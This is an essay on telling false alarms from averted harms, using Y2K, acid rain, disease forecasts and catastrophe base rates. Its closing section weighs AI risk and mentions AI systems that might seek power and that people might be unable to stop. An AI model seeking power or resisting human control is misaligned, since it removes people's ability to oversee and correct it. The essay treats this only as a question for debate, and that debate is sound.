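Managers in charge of Y2K budgets had good reasons to overspend. If they did too little, they risked blame and, in English-speaking countries, lawsuits. If nothing went wrong, they could credit their preparations, even excessive ones. Stuart Umpleby describes a British project manager who expected only small effects but kept this from his superiors because he needed their support to make changes. Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K consulting, accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell things and partly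 to get attention for a real problem.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A quarter-century later, Quiggin still held in *Y2K* that the panic was needless. But when engineers objected in the comments, he agreed that the repair work had been a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. The engineers accepted that there had been overkill. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now* goes too far in calling Y2K a con or at least a serious mistake. Nobody can say what share of the money was wasted, because no government carried out a serious evaluation.

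### Acid rain and lakes

With acid rain, scientists had measured damage in the environment before governments took most of the action.

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, and power stations and vehicles release nitrogen oxides. In the air these gases turn into sulphuric and nitric acid, which can fall in rain or snow hundreds of miles away. On the pH scale, lower numbers are more acidic and each whole step is a tenfold change in acidity. Rain in clean air has a pH of about 5.6. In the worst-affected parts of the north-eastern United States around 1980 it was about 4.3, or about 20 times as acidic.

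How acid rain affects a lake depends on the surrounding soil and rock. Limestone neutralises the acid, but thin soils over granite can't neutralise much, so the acid washes out their calcium and releases aluminium, which damages the gills of fish. This explains why lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York and in southern Norway lost fish while lakes elsewhere under similar rain did not.

Ecologists tested the effect directly at Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin. In the 1980s they divided the lake with a curtain, gradually acidified one half and left the other alone. In the acidified half, some species declined or disappeared, and some fish failed to reproduce. Researchers also reconstructed the past acidity of other lakes from the remains of algae in the mud, since different species live at different acidities. They found that many sensitive Adirondack lakes had become more acidic during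 the twentieth century.

Forecasts of how quickly the damage would spread were less accurate. In 1981 a committee of the US National Research Council warned that, at current emission rates, the number of affected lakes would more than double by 1990. American sulphur dioxide emissions fell by only about a tenth during the 1980s, so they stayed close to the rate the committee had assumed, but monitoring showed no such increase in affected lakes.

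Congress had set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, or NAPAP, in 1980 to find out how bad the problem was. NAPAP spent more than $500 million over ten years. Its surveys found that about 4% of lakes in the regions it covered were acidic, and 14% in the Adirondacks. Acid rain was the main cause in about three-quarters of the acidic lakes. Opponents of new controls quoted the 4%, and supporters pointed to the Adirondacks. Both numbers were right, and the disagreement was partly about whether a severe regional problem should count as a national one. An interim report in 1987 had made the damage look smaller by counting only lakes below pH 5, although some fish suffer at a pH well above that.

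### Forests and buildings

The most famous acid rain forecast came in 1981, when the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich told the magazine Der Spiegel that the first large German forests would die within five years and were past saving. He thought acid was releasing aluminium in the soil and killing the roots. Official surveys seemed to confirm the danger when they found damage in about a third of West Germany's forest in 1983 and half in 1984.

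The forests did not die. West Germany's 1983 order that large power stations cut their sulphur emissions is sometimes credited with saving them, but it took effect too late. Existing plants had until 1988 to comply, and Ulrich's five years ended in 1986. A forest that was past saving in 1981 should have died before most of the new equipment was running.

The surveys had measured how thin the trees' crowns were, but drought, frost, insects and age can also thin crowns. Foresters had no earlier surveys for comparison. Many trees with thin crowns recovered. Later inventories showed that forests across much of Europe had grown faster during those years, partly because the nitrogen in the pollution acted as a fertiliser.

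Pollution did kill forests in the Ore Mountains, on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Power stations there burned high-sulphur brown coal with few controls until the 1990s, and spruce died across tens of thousands of hectares. The main cause was very high concentrations of sulphur dioxide gas combined with frost. The damage shows what uncontrolled pollution can do, but it isn't evidence that the rest of Germany's forests were about to die too.

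In North America, NAPAP found no general forest decline caused by acid rain. The exception was red spruce high in the eastern mountains, where acid mist removed calcium from the needles and made them more likely to freeze. NAPAP was probably too reassuring about slower damage. At Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire, scientists put calcium back into the soil of one small valley in 1999 and compared it with an untreated valley nearby. Trees in the treated valley grew better, which suggests that calcium loss had been limiting their growth.

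Claims that acid rain damaged buildings were right about the chemistry, but the damage was hard to quantify. Acid dissolves limestone and marble, and sulphur dioxide turns their surfaces into gypsum, which washes or flakes off. But clean rain also wears stone away, and much of the damage in cities came from smoke and gas from nearby chimneys. NAPAP accepted that pollution was speeding up the decay of stone and metal, but could not give a reliable total cost.

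### After the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions to about half their 1980 level. The government issued a limited number of permits, which companies could buy and sell. Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 11.2 million in 2000 and under 1 million in 2020.

The amendments caused only part of the decline. Cheaper rail transport had already made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive to power companies, and cheap natural gas and stricter rules on other pollution later accounted for much of the reduction. Some emissions would therefore have disappeared anyway, but probably later.

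Opponents of the law also made wrong forecasts. Permits cost far less in the 1990s than industry and government had expected. Most of the law's benefit came from fewer deaths caused by fine particles in the air, which had played little part in the argument about lakes and trees.

Sulphur in lakes and streams fell fairly quickly after emissions fell, but acidity improved more slowly. Soils that had lost calcium over decades could not replace it in a few years, because it comes mainly from the slow weathering of rock. Some Adirondack lakes can support trout again, while others remain too acidic. In the north-eastern forests, scientists found the first signs of recovery in the upper soil only after about 2000, and red spruce has been growing well again.

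This slow recovery is evidence that the warning was not a false alarm. If the lakes had been naturally acidic, as some critics argued, cutting emissions should have made no difference. NAPAP's models had also projected further acidification in some regions if emissions stayed high. Nobody can check that forecast directly because emissions fell, but the lakes' response makes it believable.

### A test for failed warnings

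Three checks can help separate a false alarm from an averted harm. They work best on one claim at a time, because a famous warning usually contains several.

Places that faced the same danger and did little about it can help show whether a warning was a false alarm. The comparison is weaker if they benefited from other people's precautions, as Italy did with Y2K, or if they faced a much greater danger, as the Ore Mountains did with acid rain.

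**Damage measured before anyone acted can help show whether the threat was real.** The damage has to be specific to the threat. The disappearance of fish from lakes that had become acidic meets that standard, but thin tree crowns do not.

**The mechanism needs an independent test** of whether the cause produces the harm, and how much of it, by someone with no financial stake in the answer. Anderson's survey of Cambridge provided one for Y2K, and the experiment on the divided lake in Wisconsin did so for acid rain.

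| Claim | Untreated comparison | Damage before action | Mechanism checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K would disrupt large systems that depend on dates | Few, and suppliers' fixes protected many | Yes, mostly minor | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Averted harm, of unknown size |
| Y2K would ruin small firms | Many did nothing and were fine | Minor | Yes, at Cambridge | False alarm |
| Embedded chips would fail in huge numbers | Most chips, left alone, kept working | Very little | Yes, and faults were rare | False alarm, with a few real faults |
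| Y2K would bring down governments | Countries that did little were fine | None | No | False alarm |
| Acid rain was killing fish in sensitive lakes | Yes, half of Little Rock Lake | Yes | Yes | Real harm, partly averted |
| Affected US lakes would double by 1990 | Emissions changed little before 1990 | Yes, but not at that pace | No, for the speed | Wrong forecast |
| Germany's large forests would die by 1986 | Forests survived before most controls took effect | Ambiguous | Not at that scale | False alarm |
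| Pollution would harm vulnerable forests | Yes, the Ore Mountains and Hubbard Brook | Yes | Yes | Real harm, milder and more local than feared |
| Acid was damaging stone buildings | Stone in cleaner air decayed more slowly | Yes | Yes | Real harm, partly averted |

The same checks apply to people who said there was nothing to worry about. Quiggin said in 1999 that the Y2K bug might never do much harm, and he was right about the outcome. He deserves full credit for small firms, because those that made no repairs fared as he predicted. He deserves less for banks and hospitals, because they had spent years making repairs and would have had just as little trouble if he had been wrong about the danger.

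## Use past warnings as a base rate for the next one

When a warning is new, nobody can yet check whether places that ignored it came to harm, but readers can use the share of earlier warnings that came true as a base rate. That share depends on which warnings they include and what they count as one warning.

Of the nine claims about Y2K and acid rain in the last table, four described a real danger, four were false alarms, and one was wrong about the speed of the damage. That gives a base rate of four in nine, or 44%. Counting subjects instead of claims gives two warnings, both partly right, for a rate of 100%. Counting only the most extreme version of each, the fall of governments and the death of Germany's forests, gives zero out of two.

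These counts are all accurate, but the useful one covers past warnings like the new one. A reader who hears that a fault will disable some hospital computers should compare that warning with past claims of disruption on about the same scale, not with predictions of social collapse.

### Lists chosen for how they ended

In a 2018 newspaper essay, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker recalls religious predictions of the end of the world, forecasts of mass starvation and exhausted resources, and the Y2K panic. A picture published with the essay shows placards announcing the end of the world in 1934, 1964, 2011 and 2017. None of these disasters happened, so the base rate calculated from them is zero. Any list of failed predictions gives that result because it leaves out the warnings that came true, however many there were.

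The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite fault. Every case study in its first volume concerns a correct warning about a danger that people did nothing to prevent, as Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

A forecaster can get a fair sample by choosing which warnings to count before looking at how they turned out. The sample could be every outbreak that the World Health Organization reported in a given decade, or every health scare on a newspaper's front page in a given year. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to this than most with a book on health fears about technology between 1948 and 1971, which covers both true warnings and false alarms.

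### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked the alleged false alarms that critics of cautious regulation cite. They found 88 by searching the literature and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted only four as genuine, meaning that a regulator had acted and scientists now had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

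| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists are still unsure | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

American regulators required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. The other three genuine cases were limits on food irradiation, extra corn planted in 1971 to guard against a blight that returned but did little damage, and mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976.

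Four out of 88 is 4.5%, but this doesn't mean that only one warning in 22 is false. It is the share of the critics' accusations that passed a strict test, and other ways of counting give very different results:

- If we keep only the cases with a clear verdict, real or false, the share is 4 out of 32, or 12.5%.
- If we also count the 11 alarms on which no regulator acted, it could be as high as 15 out of 43, or 35%. The claim about the MMR vaccine was wrong even though nobody banned the vaccine.
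- If every unresolved case turns out to be harmless as well, the share of all 88 could reach 47, or 53%.

Even these figures don't apply to warnings in general, because most of the cases come from a handful of books by critics. The sample leaves out warnings that nobody complained about, many of which were presumably right, and scares that faded before anybody wrote a book about them.

The main published criticism is that the review classified risks as real too readily. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. It also counted a risk as real because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. Its list of real risks includes the flavour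 enhancer MSG, which the US Food and Drug Administration classes as generally safe.

Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they still conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. That is hard to justify when scientists haven't settled 32 of the 88 cases. Their argument against the critics' lists is stronger, because those lists counted damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as false alarms. A reader shouldn't trust a published list of false alarms without checking it.

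### Counting catastrophes instead of warnings

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt avoided the problem of choosing warnings by counting disasters. For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and picked out the events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than ten years. He found 17, of which 11 have happened since 1500:

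11 catastrophes ÷ about 520 years = 0.021, or about 2% a year

At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is about 40%. Among events this deadly, those that killed ten times as large a share of humanity were about a tenth as common. Steinhardt therefore estimates a 0.2% chance per year of an event that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

The count is rough. Smaller catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records. They have been much rarer since about 1960. Steinhardt thinks better food production may have reduced famines for good, but he is less sure that the decline in major wars will last.

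His 2% is a rate per year, and it says nothing about how often warnings come true. To find that out, we also need to know how often people warn. Imagine that specialists give a serious warning before 80% of these catastrophes, and also in 10% of the years when none follows. The odds after a warning are:

2/98 × 80/10 = 0.163, or a probability of 14%

About six in seven of these warnings would be false alarms. But the risk after a warning would be seven times as high as in an average year, so a system that is usually wrong can be well worth taking seriously.

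The base rate also depends on the size of the event. The 7 million reported deaths from COVID-19 are about 0.09% of humanity, less than a tenth of the share an event had to kill to make the list of 17. Steinhardt's rate for events that killed about 0.1% is 8% a year, or roughly one every 12 years.

These rates can be used to check Matthew Barnett's forecast of January 2020. In the online post *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, he gave more than a 2% chance that over 50 million people, about 0.6% of humanity, would die within a year. Only four of Steinhardt's 17 catastrophes were epidemics, so the base rate for an epidemic on roughly that scale is about 0.5% a year. Putting the chance four times higher was reasonable when a new virus was already spreading. The toll was far below 50 million, which was the likely outcome even if 2% was the right probability.

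### The scares before COVID-19

SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016 had all caused alarm, and none had become the disaster people feared. In January 2020 many people concluded from this that the new virus would probably fizzle out too.

"Probably" was fair, but four cases can't support much more than that. Someone who knew nothing else might start by treating every possible rate of disaster, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and it has the same effect as adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary fizzle to the record. After four real fizzles, the chance that the next scare becomes a disaster is:

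(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6, or 17%

Adding a fifth scare, such as the bird flu of the mid-2000s, lowers the estimate to 1 in 7, or 14%. The estimate would fall to 1% only after 98 scares in a row had fizzled.

A uniform prior is too pessimistic for outbreaks because it starts by giving each one a 50% chance of becoming a disaster. A reader who started at 1 in 20 would be at 1 in 24, or about 4%, after the same four scares. With only four cases, the estimate depends mostly on the starting point.

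The record also depends on the question. The 2009 flu did spread around the world, so if we ask whether a new virus will spread worldwide, the record is one in four and the uniform prior gives 2/6, or 33%. SARS and Ebola were not false alarms, since health workers had to contain them by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* suggests that the Ebola epidemic may have ended because people like Zeynep Tufekci raised the alarm. Those two cases are a reason to expect prompt action to work, so they don't support doing nothing.

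The four scares had also ended for reasons that might not apply again. People with SARS were infectious mainly after they became visibly ill, so hospitals could find them. The 2009 flu was mild. Ebola spreads through contact with bodily fluids, and Zika mostly through mosquitoes. By the end of January, doctors had good evidence that the new virus spread easily between people and that travellers had infected others outside China.

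To see how much this should have mattered, suppose rapid spread between people was three times as likely with a virus that would become a disaster as with one that would fizzle out, and transmission within several countries was four times as likely. These ratios are guesses, and because the two signs overlap, multiplying them to get 12 probably overstates the evidence. The table therefore also shows the result of using only the stronger sign.

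| Chance before the evidence | After the stronger sign (ratio of 4) | After both (ratio of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 44% | 71% |
| 4% | 15% | 34% |

Even the sceptical reader who uses only one sign ends up at 15%, too high to dismiss the virus as another scare.

The case counts supported the same conclusion. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* quotes a 6 February article in which Kelsey Piper reported 24,324 cases in China, 3,887 of them new that day. The total had grown by 19% in a day and was already three times the number of cases in the whole SARS outbreak. Anyone still using SARS as a base rate needed to explain why the new virus would stop when it had already spread so much further.

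### Disease forecasts that were too high

Past warnings can also show whether forecasters tend to exaggerate. Ioannidis and colleagues point to the 2009 swine flu, when British modelling predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths. In fact, 457 people died, so the lowest prediction was nearly seven times too high and the highest 142 times too high. The government's chief medical officer had warned that as many as 65,000 could die. The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response* describes plans to buy 132 million doses of vaccine, two for everyone in the country.

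Their other example is weaker. They write that modellers expected up to 150,000 British deaths from foot-and-mouth disease, but the paper they cite is about BSE, or "mad cow disease", which can cause vCJD, a fatal brain disease, in people. *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2002) gave a range of 50 to 50,000 future deaths from infected cattle. The upper limit rose to 150,000 only in the paper's worst-case scenario for BSE also having spread among sheep, and nobody knew whether any sheep had caught it.

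The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) counts 178 British deaths from vCJD. About 100 of them came before 2002, which leaves roughly 75 later deaths. That is inside the range for cattle, though close to the bottom, so the forecast didn't fail. But its upper limit was 1,000 times its lower one, and a range that wide is likely to include the outcome without giving a government much help in deciding what to do.

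One or two forecasts that were too high are not enough to recalibrate the next one. A reader in March 2020 who remembered swine flu might have decided to divide British epidemic forecasts by seven. That would have reduced Neil Ferguson's forecast of fewer than 20,000 COVID-19 deaths under the government's policies to fewer than 3,000, but the actual number passed 20,000 within weeks.

### Acting on a warning that will probably be wrong

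A base rate gives the likelihood of harm, but the decision also depends on what a precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent, as with the household supplies in February 2020. The 1976 swine flu programme shows how small a chance of harm can justify acting. In January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one from 1918, and one died. Experts feared an epidemic the following winter, partly because they knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines. According to Hansen and Tickner, the flu pandemics of 1968 and 1957 had cost the United States $3.9 billion and $7 billion respectively.

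If the vaccine could have prevented the entire $3.9 billion cost of another pandemic like the one in 1968, the $135 million programme was worth its price if the chance of such a pandemic was above 3.5% ($135 million divided by $3.9 billion). But only 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated. If vaccinating a fifth of the population would have prevented only a fifth of the loss, the required chance rises to about 17%. The vaccine also caused some deaths, which raises the required chance further.

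The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner count the programme among their four genuine false alarms, but they don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what officials knew at the time. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. By some accounts, the head of the CDC discussed this with a few colleagues and rejected it, fearing that too many people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. When there is time to wait, preparing in stages, as the adviser suggested, keeps most of the protection and greatly reduces the damage from a false alarm.

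People who agree on the odds can still make opposite decisions. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Scott Alexander recalls surveying an online forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Regular users, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15%. The regulars thought a small chance of a very long life was worth the money.

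The superforecaster Tom Liptay similarly told UnHerd that governments should prepare for "the 95% outcome", one so bad that only 5% of possibilities are worse. The article compares this with Russian roulette, which people refuse to play even though they would survive five times out of six.

Taleb and colleagues go further, arguing that comparing average gains and losses makes sense only when you can recover from a loss. Someone who accepts a 1% risk of ruin every year has a 63% chance of ruin within a century. For such risks, they would demand evidence that something is harmless before allowing it. They compare this to leaving a plane before take-off because you doubt the pilot's skill.

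Taken alone, this rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues therefore restrict it to dangers that multiply and can affect everybody, such as contagious diseases. That excludes most warnings, but it doesn't settle what to do when the precaution could be ruinous too. Pinker cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush justified by saying that the proof of Iraq's weapons might come as a mushroom cloud. Pinker also blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

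### The cost of crying wolf

The harm from false alarms goes beyond the money people spend on precautions. Pinker argues that people can worry about only so much, so far-fetched dangers distract them from climate change and nuclear war. Constant talk of doom may also make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey can't show that warnings caused this attitude, since people who already felt that way may have been more willing to believe the warnings.

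Ioannidis and colleagues worry that as epidemics become easier to detect, there will be more opportunities to declare emergencies. That would also change the base rate, the share of alarms that turn out to be right. If a serious pandemic comes once every 25 years and health agencies raise five alarms in that time, one in five is right. If better testing leads them to raise 50, only one in 50 is right, even though serious pandemics are just as frequent. People still using the old rate would then overestimate the risk behind each new alarm, and a public used to false alarms might ignore the correct one.

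A run of false alarms doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster is unreliable. If a disaster is bad enough to justify precautions at a 10% chance, nine out of ten warnings from a perfectly calibrated forecaster who warns at that level will be false alarms. Nine such warnings in a row would all be false alarms 39% of the time. If the forecaster had put the chance at 50% each time, nine false alarms in a row would happen only 0.2% of the time, and listeners would have good reason to stop believing the stated probabilities.

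This is another reason to state a probability with every warning. The boy who cried wolf claimed to be certain. The villagers were right to trust him less, but they should still have checked when the wolf did come, since walking up the hill took little effort.

### What survivors cannot have seen

People sometimes add that every past prediction of human extinction has failed. That had to be the case, because nobody would be left to see one come true.

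If the chance of human extinction were 1% per century in 1,000 worlds and 50% in another 1,000, about 951 of the safer worlds and 31 of the dangerous ones would still have people after five centuries. Historians in all the surviving worlds would find the same record of five centuries without an extinction, so "we have always survived so far" would sound just as convincing in a world that was about to end.

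Philosophers disagree about whether survival is still some evidence of safety. If you think of yourself as a random survivor from all 2,000 worlds, you have a 97% chance of being in a safe one. If you reason that you could only have found yourself alive, the record is equally probable in both kinds of world, so you should stay at the 50% you started with.

This problem doesn't affect smaller catastrophes, because an event that kills 10% of humanity leaves plenty of witnesses. We can also study the extinction of other species. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives an average of about one extinction per species every million years, or 0.01% per century, but the rate varies widely. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34% of mammals died out, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. Steinhardt, following a review, attributes this mainly to the arrival of humans,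 made worse by climate change. A species that meets a new and very capable competitor therefore belongs in a much more dangerous reference class than one that doesn't.

### Failed dooms and the danger from AI

Pinker treats the fear that AI will wipe out humanity as part of what he calls "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". He doesn't claim that every warning is false, and he gives separate reasons for doubting this one. He thinks people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which humans evolved but a designed system need not have. He also finds it implausible that engineers clever enough to build such a system would put it in charge of the world without testing it.

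The objection that past panics lacked expert support applies to the placards, since no group of specialists expected the world to end in 2011. It doesn't apply to Y2K, because those warnings came from computer scientists. Many of the people most worried about AI work on it, but Y2K shows that specialists can also be wrong about how far a real fault will spread.

Another reply is that people averted some of the predicted disasters on the list. That is partly true of Y2K, though Pinker, like John Quiggin, points to the countries and small businesses that did little and had no trouble. Pinker also names the ozone hole as a problem the world dealt with, so a fair count of past warnings would include that one as correct.

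Steinhardt thinks AI shares worrying features with the things that have caused catastrophes on the scale he counted. Like a pathogen, it can copy itself and adapt quickly, and like an army, it may be able to coordinate and seek power. He notes that no technology has directly caused a catastrophe of that size, so being a new technology isn't enough to put AI far above the base rate.

The base rate for disaster is close to zero if AI belongs with past technology scares, but much higher if it belongs with new competitors that arrive among unprepared species. Choosing between these groups requires judging whether AI systems will seek power and whether people will be able to stop them, and Pinker and the people he criticises already disagree about those questions.
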